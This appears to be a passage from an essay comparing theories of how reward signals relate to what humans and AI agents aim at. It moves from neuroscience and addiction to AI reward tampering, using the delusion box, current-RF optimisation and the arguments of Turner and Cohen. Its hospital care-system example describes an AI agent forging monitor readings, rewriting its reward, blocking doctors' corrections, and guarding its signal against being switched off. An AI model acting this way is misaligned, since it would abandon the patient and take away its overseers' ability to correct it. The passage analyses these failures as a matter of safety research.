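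There is some evidence that the brain tracks distances like these. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people ran a virtual zoo and earned money according to the number of lions or elephants they had, whichever was smaller. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance, independently of the total number of animals. But Juechems and Summerfield point out that the participants were earning money, so balancing the zoo may have been only a means to that end. They also concede that some behaviour doesn't fit the model, such as sneaking an extra bite of dessert when already full.

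The main objection to the goal-based view is that it is circular. If reward comes from achieving goals, and people choose goals for the reward, nothing gets the process started. Juechems and Summerfield admit this, and that they don't know how people arrive at their goals. They suggest that basic needs lead to simple goals and then to more complex ones, and that people copy goals from friends and advertising. But a goal that a person adopts only to meet a basic need is instrumental, so the suggestion about needs doesn't yet explain how anything becomes a final aim.

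*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a computer simulation to show how a learner might adopt a goal from someone else. Each learner moved around a small grid, and a simulated caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square. Another learner had also been training a model of the caregiver's rewards, which it then used to reward itself. It kept reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

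In a different task, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached a goal, and the learner could help by moving a boulder out of the way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the learner internalised this helpful behaviour too. But the simulation ends the regress only by making the nativist assumption that the learner wants the caregiver's approval from the start. A learner can also acquire a reward from someone else without acquiring their goal. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner went around in loops that earned a lot of internal reward, and it reached the square less often.

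Rigoli thinks rats provide better evidence of acquired aims. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005), rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then put them off the sugar water by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. Afterwards the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they valued the cue in itself and no longer as a means to the sugar water.

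That conclusion seems premature, because simple temporal-difference learning predicts the same behaviour. Suppose the cue had acquired an estimated value of 9 during training. Making the sugar repellent while the cue is absent doesn't change that estimate. If a rat then presses the lever and the cue appears, the prediction error is 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, and the rat learns to press. The rat may be pressing because its estimate is out of date, without having a new aim. If so, the estimate should fall as the cue keeps appearing without food, and the rat should eventually stop. If the rat kept pressing indefinitely, that would be much better evidence of a new aim.

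### The signal as evidence

In de Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, the reward signal is evidence about a quantity he calls basic value. The signal updates the mind's estimates of basic value, but the mind tries to maximise basic value itself. He compares this with seeing, where light on the retina updates our estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree and not the retina. Similarly, a parent's pleasant reaction to a laughing baby would be evidence that the baby's happiness is worth pursuing.

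In the formal version, basic value depends on a latent variable $\theta$, a feature that the agent never observes directly. The agent starts with some probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule when a signal $o$ arrives:

$$P(\theta \mid o) \propto P(o \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance that an unfamiliar pill is worth taking for its own sake. The parent expects a good signal 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one good signal the probability rises to 31%, and after three it is 88%. But if the parent knows that the pill always produces the signal, whether or not it is worth taking, the probability stays at 10% however often they take it. According to evidentialism, a person who knows that the button causes the signal can likewise disregard it, as they would an optical illusion.

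Evidentialism also explains how reasoning can change what we want. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The view avoids the regress too, because the target never changes and the person only revises their estimate of what has value. An experiment that Rigoli describes fits evidentialism well. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed it just as often when they were full, as long as no food came. They stopped only after they had eaten some of the food while full, as if they needed evidence that it was worth less to them in that state.

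One objection is that we can check our estimate of the distance to a tree by walking to it, but it is unclear what would count as checking an estimate of basic value. If the only way to correct that estimate is with more signals, calling some of them misleading seems arbitrary. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is defined by its role in the mind, and that nothing in the world has to match it. He imagines a man named Kurt who pursues holiness, and whose actions we can explain even if nothing is holy.

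This reply works for explaining behaviour. It is less helpful with de Font-Reaulx's result that a learner's estimates converge on the true values if the signals aren't systematically misleading, because that result assumes there are true values. An evidentialist could say that a signal is misleading by a person's own standards when the person believes it has nothing to do with what is worthwhile. That would explain why a parent would refuse the drug, but it doesn't show that the parent's other estimates are right.

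De Font-Reaulx says that everything we want, we want in pursuit of basic value. His model assigns basic value to events themselves, so the parent need not want the child's recovery only as a source of something else. The recovery produces relief as a further effect, but it doesn't have to produce value in that way. In this respect, evidentialism resembles Carruthers's theory that pleasure represents the outcome as good.

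### Addiction as a test

Addiction is a test for evidentialism. Many people with addictions know where the reward signal comes from, so if evidentialism is right, they should be able to disregard it, but often they can't.

Evidentialism explains part of this. If the signal were the target, the woman with the electrode would have been succeeding, and she would have had no reason to ask others to take the control away. An evidentialist can say that she recognised the stimulation as misleading. A defender of the signal can answer that her anxiety and her injured finger sent bad signals too. Evidentialism can also explain the cocaine users who thought both buttons were placebos. They didn't know a drug was affecting them, so they couldn't correct for it.

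The difficulty is that people with addictions may know that the drug's reward is misleading, sincerely want to quit, and take the drug anyway. This might be like an optical illusion, in which two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found that they are the same length. But someone who has measured the lines has no trouble acting on the measurement.

De Font-Reaulx's mathematics may explain this. The parent who disregarded the pill was using Bayes' rule and knew the cause of the signal. De Font-Reaulx also shows that a learner using the simpler temporal-difference rule can learn basic value if the signal is right on average. But as in the fever example, that rule ignores where a signal came from. If the brain's dopamine system learns roughly this way, knowing about the drug won't stop the system from raising its estimate of the drug's value. Only slower, reflective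 thinking could correct the estimate, and it might fail.

Even with this addition, evidentialism leaves out much of what Robinson and Berridge describe. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person more reactive for months or years. The person then wants the drug more without liking it more, and sometimes without expecting to like it. The wanting comes in bursts, often when they see something associated with the drug, and stress makes it stronger. Stress isn't evidence that the drug has become more valuable. It seems to increase how strongly an estimate of the drug's value motivates the person without changing the estimate, and evidentialism doesn't account for this effect.

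Evidentialism can explain why addiction is a mistake by the person's own standards, and perhaps how the mistake begins, but explaining why it lasts and grows also requires the neuroscience of wanting. The goal-based view does not explain addiction any better. Juechems and Summerfield can adjust a parameter in their distance formula so that getting the drug dominates every other goal, but this describes addiction without explaining how one goal came to dominate.

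### How a child becomes the source of the signal

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire combines an innate signal with an acquired aim. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder thinks that a person desires something for its own sake when their mental representation of it tends to set off the brain's reward signal and can do so by itself, not only through its association with something else. On this theory, a parent desires the child's flourishing if representing the child as flourishing sets off the signal. The signal makes this state a desire, and what the parent represents, the child's flourishing, is the object of that desire.

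This view explains self-stimulation differently. An electrode sets off the signal without the rat having to represent anything as good. The rat learns to press the lever, but it may have no desire, in Schroeder's sense, for the stimulation itself. A false report would also set off the parent's signal, by making the parent represent the child as doing well, but the parent's desire would still be unsatisfied.

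The reviewer thinks that Schroeder's theory has odd results for simpler desires. It implies that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping blood sugar and other levels near their set points, because the hypothalamus monitors those levels. The reviewer finds it implausible that the child wants this for its own sake. The theory also relies on dopamine being a fairly pure reward signal, but dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well. About 14% of them also fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal may be able to do something about them.

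Schroeder's theory covers which representations count as desires, but not how a particular child comes to matter. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes a process he calls reward attachment. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan starts with innate responses to companionship with his father and friends and to displays of athletic skill. Through repeated experience he becomes attached to the team, so that it becomes the reward object and its fortunes set off the reward signal from then on.

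A parent's attachment might begin with innate responses to a baby's smell, warmth and smile. Sripada suggests that latent-variable learning gives a rough first account of the next step, in which the parent's brain infers a single lasting thing, this child, behind those sensations, and the reward signal comes to depend on how the child is doing. A phone call from a grown son who has found a job can then delight a parent who can't smell him or see him smile. Sheep show something like the beginning of this process. A ewe learns her lamb's odour soon after birth, and Jamieson and Kohl report that she later has trouble recognising it if researchers numb her medial amygdala in the first hours.

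Reward attachment offers the goal-based view a way out of the regress, since it starts from innate responses and ends with a particular child. But Sripada also holds that the innate basis is fixed, however much the agent learns from reward. He rejects the comparison with a Bayesian who starts with poor beliefs and ends with good ones. The Bayesian's standard of accuracy stays the same, he says, and the reward function corresponds to that standard, not to the beliefs. De Font-Reaulx agrees that the ultimate target never changes. They differ over whether the agent's reward function is that target or the agent has to estimate the target from its signals.

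### What would tell the accounts apart

The accounts agree about an ordinary recovery. They make different predictions when something interferes with the signal and the person knows about it.

| Situation | The signal is the target | An acquired aim is the target | The signal is evidence of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe device will set off the signal while the child stays ill | The parent wants the device | The device is no use to the parent | The parent disregards the signal |
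| A medicine will block the signal for good, but helping will still cure the child | The parent has no reason left to help | The parent still wants to help | The parent still wants to help, because of past evidence |
| A new hobby felt good only because of a hidden drug, and the person finds out | The hobby is worth repeating with the drug | It depends on whether the hobby has become an aim | The person wants the hobby less |

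The hidden drug would be the most practical case to test. Researchers could give volunteers a mild drug that boosts the signal while they try an unfamiliar activity, and tell only half of them what it does. Later, without the drug, everyone could choose how long to spend on the activity. If the signal works as evidence and people can take its source into account, the informed group should choose to spend less time on it. If both groups choose equal time, the learning probably doesn't depend on the signal's source, just as the temporal-difference rule doesn't. Researchers would have to measure wanting by what people do and liking by how they react, because a questionnaire might not distinguish the two.

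To test reward attachment, researchers could remove the innate cues after an attachment had formed. A ewe might go on seeking a lamb whose smell no longer pleased her, or a fan might keep following his team long after his father and friends had lost interest. If the attachment faded about as quickly as a rat's interest in a cue that no longer predicts food, it was probably only a learned prediction of something else. If it lasted, the lamb or the team would have become a source of reward in its own right. This experiment would distinguish evidentialism from simple learning but would do little to test the views of Sripada and Schroeder.

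## Agents that maximise a signal and agents that evaluate the world

Neuroscientists have to work out what a brain maximises, but a machine's designer can write down what the machine should maximise as a formula. We can then use the formula to score each possible plan, including plans that interfere with the signal, and find which scores best.

Suppose a hospital builds a system to look after the sick child. A monitor measures the child's health and shows a good or bad reading. A reward program sends the system 1 for a good reading and 0 for a bad one. The system can predict the results of its plans, including their effects on the monitor and on its own software.

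A signal-maximising agent ranks plans by the reward signal it expects to receive. It picks the plan $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that arrives at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. A state-evaluating agent applies its present evaluation to the states of the world it expects, so it picks the plan with the largest value of

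$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_0(S_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $U_0$ is the agent's evaluation at the moment of choosing. In this example, $U_0$ is 1 if the child is well and 0 if the child is ill.

For simplicity, suppose that only tomorrow's result counts. If the system treats the child, the child has an 80% chance of being well, and the monitor will report the result accurately. If it alters the monitor instead, a good reading is certain, but the child has only a 10% chance of recovering without treatment. The system can also rewrite its own evaluation (in the signal-maximising system, the reward program) so that every outcome scores 1. It would then have no reason to treat the child, so the chance of recovery is again 10%.

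| Plan | Expected reward received | Expected score by the present evaluation | Expected score by the evaluation in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the child | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alter the monitor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rewrite the evaluation | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The signal-maximising agent prefers altering the monitor or rewriting the reward program to treating the child, and is indifferent between the two. The state-evaluating agent treats the child. The last column shows why the definition includes the word "present". An agent that scored each plan by the evaluation it would have afterwards would evaluate the child's condition rather than the signal, but it would still choose to rewrite its evaluation.

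Now suppose that an attempt to alter the monitor works only with probability $p$, and brings no reward if it fails. The signal-maximising agent will treat the child as long as $p$ is below 0.8. A hospital that secured the monitor well would see excellent care from this agent until the security lapsed or the agent became better at getting past it. The state-evaluating agent treats the child whatever $p$ is. It also has a reason to protect the monitor, because it needs accurate readings to choose the right treatment.

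Both formulas describe how an agent ranks plans, and they leave open which kind of agent training on reward would produce.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), ask what different agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The world produces an observation $o$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives $d(o)$. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. The agent can therefore change everything it observes, whereas altering the monitor changes only one instrument's readings.

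Ring and Orseau's idealised agents consider every computable world that fits their experience and plan perfectly, which no real computer could do. Ring and Orseau also give arguments rather than full proofs for most of their claims.

The first agent learns from reward, which arrives as part of its observations. Such an agent will program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability that there is a box, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it would earn honestly if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, even if honest work in a world without a box would earn the full reward. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

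$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns 0.8, this happens when the agent is about 83% sure. Ring and Orseau assume the agent can become sure enough by exploring.

Replacing the reward with a goal does not avoid this if the goal is a condition on the agent's observations, as it is for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. That agent can reach its goal only once, and doing so gives a utility of 1, halved for each step of delay. Suppose the care system's goal is to see three normal temperature readings in a row. Treating the child would produce them after ten steps, for a utility of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024. The delusion box, if it exists, could produce them in three steps, for a utility of $2^{-3}$, or 1/8. The agent will therefore use the box if it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of existing, so even a 1 in 100 chance is enough.

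The agent understands its goal correctly when it forges three normal readings, because the goal requires only those readings and doesn't mention the child. A designer who replaces "maximise reward" with "achieve this" gains nothing if "this" refers only to what the agent will see.

A third agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly, also uses the box, because it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It is the only one that doesn't keep using the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from a sequence it had programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best design for a general AI. But it could be unsafe as a nurse, because it would care about the child's condition only as a source of information, and it might learn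 more by leaving an illness untreated.

The reward-learning agent can change its reward without changing its other observations, like the parent who takes the drug. The goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations, so it can no longer tell how the child is doing, like the parent who believes the false report.

An agent that has arranged to receive a constant reward of 1 could still lose it if its code were changed. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can make such changes. They argue, for a simple case, that the reward-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. A care system that had altered its monitor might likewise stop attending to the child and try to keep the technician from changing its code.

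### Letting the present evaluation judge the plan

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why stronger defences around a reward signal don't remove an agent's motive to tamper with it. The example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns from reward and plans as well as possible. Its programmers press a button whenever it does something they like, so AIXI has a reason to take control of the button. The programmers could replace the button with a sealed box inside the agent that issues rewards, and even make the box intelligent enough to punish any attempt to modify it. But as long as the agent ranks plans by the rewards the box will issue, it has a reason to find a way past the punishment.

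Alternatively, the agent can predict what each plan would lead to and score those predictions with the box as it is now. In Demski and Garrabrant's words, "plans to hack the box are evaluated by the box itself", and the box gives them a low score. Both agents can contain the same box and make the same predictions about the world, but one predicts what the box will output after the plan is carried out, while the other uses the current box to score the plan's predicted results. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that the agent defeats one defence after another until the designer makes this change, which removes the problem.

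They credit the design to Daniel Dewey, who called it an observation-utility maximiser. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which isn't a goal people have for them. An observation-utility maximiser has its own utility function, which scores its whole history of interaction with the world.

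The name is a little misleading, because a utility function that depended only on observations would give us the goal-seeking agent again, with the same tendency to use the delusion box. Including the agent's actions helps, because the utility function can then distinguish a history in which the system gives medicine and then sees good readings from one in which it rewires the monitor first, and can score the rewiring at 0.

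In principle, a designer can often prevent tampering by choosing the right reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function over histories that rewards only that policy. But to write this function, the designer would have to know what the system should do at every step, and could then program the system to do it directly. A useful reward function has to recognise success however the system achieves it, which is much harder if the system can influence whether it appears to have succeeded.

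Dewey's "value learners" begin without knowing their utility function and learn it from experience, so designers don't have to write it out by hand. The designer does have to specify what counts as evidence about it, and reward itself can serve as this evidence. *value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion of Dewey's proposal, argues that a value learner can't cheat in the traditional sense by giving itself a utility function that is easy to satisfy, because it updates its utility function by an abstract rule and not by a physical event in the machine. The rule determines which actions and observations count, so a system that overwrote part of its memory wouldn't learn anything about what to value by doing so.

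This deals with rewriting the evaluation, but forged evidence is still a problem. Suppose the designer's rule treats every good reading, even one from an altered monitor, as evidence that the system's latest action was valuable. The system could then follow the rule correctly and still "learn" that neglecting the child is valuable, by altering the monitor.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

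Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way for an agent to discount a forged reading. The agent first uses its actions and observations to infer a model of its environment, and then computes utility from the state of the model. If $h$ is the agent's history, $q$ is the model it has learned, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, then the utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

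The agent works out how good things would be in each situation that could have produced its observations, and weights each value by the probability of that situation.

Suppose the care system's model has two possible states: the child is well (utility 1) or ill (utility 0). If the system has treated the child and sees a good reading, the probability that the child is well is 1, because the monitor is reliable, and the expected utility is 1. If the system has instead altered the monitor, it sees the same good reading. But its model includes the fact that an altered monitor always shows a good reading, so the reading gives no information about the child. The probability that the child is well stays at 0.1, and the expected utility is 0.1. The goal-seeking agent gives both readings the same score because it has no model state to apply its goal to.

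Hibbard arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges them to be reasonably happy, based on his mental model of them rather than on anything he currently sees or hears. Because he wants them to be well, he also wants to avoid delusions that would make this model wrong. He can still watch films, because he knows they are make-believe and doesn't use them to update his beliefs about the real world.

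In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard uses the same idea to explain why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. From his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values both now, so he counts this as a bad outcome, even though his future self might not mind. This reasoning uses both parts of the state-evaluating formula, since he judges the state of the world and does so by his present values.

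Hibbard showed in two worked examples that agents of this kind don't delude themselves, but he acknowledges that he didn't prove this for any broad class of agents.

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues have separate names for the two ways of cheating in the care system. They call rewriting the reward program reward function (RF) tampering. Altering the monitor is RF-input tampering, because the program still works but receives false information. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

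A system can also get reward it shouldn't without tampering. For example, if the reward program rewards a normal temperature, the system might give the child a drug that lowers the fever without treating the infection. The thermometer is accurate and the program is intact, but the designer has rewarded the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues leave out this kind of failure, which matters when judging their solutions.

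One solution to reward function tampering came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He was designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. He let the agent evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$, and the agent is choosing at step $k$, the change is from

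$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Rewriting the reward function changes $\Theta$ at later steps, but $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses, so the rewriting no longer improves the score.

This doesn't prevent input tampering. Suppose the care system uses its current reward program, but the program scores monitor readings rather than the child's condition. Treatment still scores 0.8. Rewriting the program now scores 0.1, because the untouched monitor will show a good reading only if the child recovers unaided. But altering the monitor scores 1, because the current program gives a good reading the maximum score. So the system tampers with the monitor and leaves its software alone. Ring and Orseau also noticed this, and remark that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

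Current-RF optimisation also doesn't correct a reward function that was wrong to begin with, and it can make the mistake harder to fix. Suppose the doctors decide that the care system gives too little weight to pain, and plan to update its evaluation. After the update it would use a gentler treatment, which gives the child a 70% chance of recovery instead of 80%. The present evaluation counts only recovery, so accepting the update scores 0.7 and blocking it scores 0.8. The system therefore has a reason to keep the doctors away from its software. Hibbard's argument about methamphetamine uses the same reasoning. Any agent that judges changes to its values by its present values will resist corrections as well as corruption, unless its present values give weight to being corrected.

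Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids this by planning as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, even though this may be false. The care system would then predict that it will give the more effective treatment with or without the update. Both options score 0.8, so it has no incentive to block the doctors, but it also has no incentive to call them in.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. One number sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock, and the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular tile. At the start the numbers reward rocks instead of diamonds, but a user will correct them if the agent walks past.

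| Agent | Switches the numbers itself? | Avoids the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Yes: it sets both to +1 and collects everything | It has no need of the user's correction |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees how an update would change its later actions | No | Yes |
| Uses its current reward function and plans as if it would always be in force | No | No |

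The agent in the last row can behave wastefully. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while, meet the user, and then have to push them out again to make room for diamonds. It also doesn't prepare for a change of objective, so it could end up unable to achieve the new one. A care system like this might use up the last of the painkillers just before the doctors told it to start reducing pain.

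These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in a hospital. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the care system's reward program, the system might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Another is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. A third, for agents that foresee updates, is that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. If it did, the system might change the program just to learn from how the staff reacted.

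To prevent input tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a version of Hibbard's idea that they call belief-based rewards. The reward function evaluates the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The system could then try to alter its own beliefs until it is certain that the child is well, which is the same problem that the set-point model of Juechems and Summerfield had with the parent who believes a false report. The solution is again to use the current version, in this case the system's current model of the world. The system predicts its future beliefs with that model, which implies that an altered monitor provides no information.

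Given the assumptions, an agent that does this and plans as if its current model and reward function would stay the same has no incentive for either kind of tampering. But the reward function has to identify the agent's beliefs correctly. If it scores one belief as though it were another, the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that are scored wrongly. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, how the task is going. If nothing the agent could observe depended on whether the child had recovered, there would be no reason for its beliefs to represent the recovery.

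Everitt and colleagues prefer removing the reason for tampering to simpler measures such as locking the monitor away or encrypting the reward program. They don't expect those measures to keep up with increasingly capable systems, which may find ways around most defences. In 2021, however, they still had to turn their principles into practical algorithms and test them.

### A state of the world that includes the sensor

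An agent can be prone to wireheading even if its utility function refers to the state of the world. In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) construct a utility function on states that endorses wireheading. Earlier in the paper, they seem to suggest that such a utility function is enough to prevent it, since they say that a reward-maximising agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility-maximising agent would not.

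Their example relies on the fact that a sensor is part of the world. Write a state as $(c, d)$, where $c$ includes the child's condition and $d$ describes what the signalling equipment does to the true score before passing it on. Let $u'(c)$ be the true score, which is 1 if the child is well and 0 if not. Now define

$$u(c, d) = d(u'(c))$$

If the equipment is intact, $d$ leaves the score unchanged, and $u$ is 1 only when the child is well. If the system has altered the equipment, $d$ turns every score into 1, and $u$ is 1 even when the child is ill. So the expected utility is 0.8 for treatment and 1 for altering the equipment.

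This agent fits the definition of a state-evaluating agent. It uses its present evaluation to rate the states it expects, and it isn't deceived about any of them. It expects the child to be ill and the equipment to send a 1, and it rates that state as highly as one in which the child is well.

Everitt and Hutter also show that the agent has no incentive to deceive itself if $u$ depends only on $c$, so that a state gets the same score whatever has happened to the equipment. The agent's expected utility then depends only on $c$ too. A small violation of this condition matters little when one plan is clearly better. If altering the equipment could change the score of a state by at most 0.05, treatment would still be worth at least 0.75 and altering the equipment at most 0.15. The same violation could change the agent's choice if the two plans were almost tied.

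The example also complicates the comparison with parents, because a parent's future pleasure is a state of the world too. A hedonistic parent can rank plans by the state-evaluating formula, using a $U_0$ that depends only on how the parent will feel, and would enter Nozick's machine. The formula prevents wireheading in a parent only if $U_0$ is about the child and leaves out the parent's feelings. For an AI, $U_0$ must likewise leave out the AI's own equipment.

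### What the agent's beliefs refer to

Suppose a designer has met Everitt and Hutter's condition, and the care system's evaluation depends on a single variable in its model, which is meant to represent the child's health. The system still cannot observe the child's health directly. It uses readings, records and a memory of its own actions to estimate how likely the child is to be well, and it acts on that estimate.

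The estimate may be wrong. Hibbard's note gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A model-based utility function doesn't prevent such mistakes, but Hibbard reasonably points out that an agent with a model that bad would have worse problems than wireheading. More evidence, such as a good look at the pistol, could correct the mistake.

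More evidence may not help if the variable stands for the wrong thing. While the system was learning its model, the child's health, the monitor's readings and the nurses' written records would nearly always have agreed, so a variable that tracked the records would have predicted the system's observations about as well as one that tracked the child. If the designer attached the evaluation to the variable for the records, the system would have a reason to forge them. It would correctly predict that the records would show a recovery, and elsewhere in its model it might correctly represent the child as ill. Because its predictions would all be accurate, its observations would give it no reason to change them.

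Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications of the things it should care about, which it then matches to structures in the model it learns. A specification might describe a person by name and address, or include photographs and recordings. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. But the specification could also match something the designer didn't intend. A photograph of a healthy child, for example, resembles another photograph at least as closely as it resembles a healthy child. Demski and Garrabrant warn that using a system that is only fairly good at recognising humans could lead back to wireheading. Everitt and Hutter add that when the system's model is a neural network, its designers may be unable to tell what its internal states represent, which makes it very hard to write a utility function for those states. The pointers problem is researchers' name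 for the difficulty of making a machine's values refer to the right things in the world. A care system can have this problem even if it never tampers with its monitor or its code.

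## Whether training on reward makes a system want reward

For most present AI systems, engineers train a neural network by using a reward signal to adjust its internal connections, rather than writing out the ranking formula. The finished network might rank plans by expected reward, by the state of the child, or by something nobody intended. It might also rely on habits and do little planning. Researchers disagree about which to expect.

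### Turner's argument that reward need not become the aim

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes how a system thinks and need not become what it wants. He counts a system as wanting reward if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Applied to the robot that receives +1 for each can in its bin, his argument goes like this:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
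2. While the robot is learning, most of those computations concern cans, such as spotting one and reaching for it. Hardly any concern the +1.
3. So training builds up a tendency to seek cans, and the robot makes its later choices on that basis.
4. The robot may eventually understand that pressing a button would send it +1s directly, but it will judge this plan by the aims it already has. Pressing the button puts no cans in the bin, and the reward would train the robot to press again instead of collecting cans. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

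The first premise describes how common training algorithms work, and few people dispute it. Most of the argument depends on the second. Turner defends it by imagining that the robot works in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to start out thinking that picking up a can will lead to a blue wall, and he sees no better reason to expect early thoughts about reward. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the robot's actions affect its reward but not the colour of the wall. A learner that looks for the effects of its actions therefore has more use for a concept of reward than for a concept of wall colour.

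Turner argues that training needn't produce systems that want reward, even though it favours systems that get a lot of it, because it favours anything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a system is rewarded for putting cans in the bin and every can is red, training selects equally for getting reward, for putting cans in the bin and for putting red things in the bin. Natural selection likewise favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't have that as their main aim.

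There are also proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they require the agent to try every option, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. If a robot never presses the button, it never receives the reward for pressing it, so training can't reinforce that action.

Turner makes some exceptions. AIXI would seek reward because it is defined to maximize it. He also expects trained systems to have weaker, secondary desires for reward, as many people do. If the robot hit the button by accident early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. His conclusion therefore depends on the order in which the robot learns things.

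### Cohen's argument that a capable agent will test its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about very capable agents. The paper describes an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward when they like something about the world, and it has to work out what they liked. The agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

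Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as matching the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or as matching the number the camera saw, which he calls the proximal model. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit the data perfectly.

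The care system has the same problem, since its reward might depend on the child's health or on the monitor's reading. Cohen's argument that such an agent will end up controlling its own signal needs five assumptions:

1. A sufficiently capable agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the information is worth the cost.
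3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. It has some way to gain lasting control of the signal.

Given the first four, the agent will run a test, such as holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would drop the distal model. Given the fifth, it would then protect its control of the camera against anything that might interfere, including people who wanted to switch the agent off.

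A calculation shows how much depends on the second and third assumptions. Suppose the care system assigns probability $q$ to the proximal model and will work for $N$ days. As before, a child has an 80% chance of being well with treatment and a 10% chance without it. The system can spend the first day altering the monitor to see what happens. If reward follows the monitor, the system will earn 1 a day instead of 0.8, a gain of 0.2 on each of the $N$ days. If reward follows the child's health, the system loses 0.7 on the first day and then goes back to treatment. The test is worth running when

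$$0.2\,qN > 0.7\,(1-q)$$

For a system that will be at work for 1,000 days, the test is worth running if $q$ is at least about 0.35%. For one that will be at work for only five days, $q$ has to be at least about 41%. If $q$ is one in a billion, the system would have to be at work for almost ten million years to make the test worth running.

Cohen thinks a chess program would never test whether its reward depends on a planet, a computer and people who run chess games on it, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler explanation. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job would find that kind of explanation, the proximal model, much less far-fetched.

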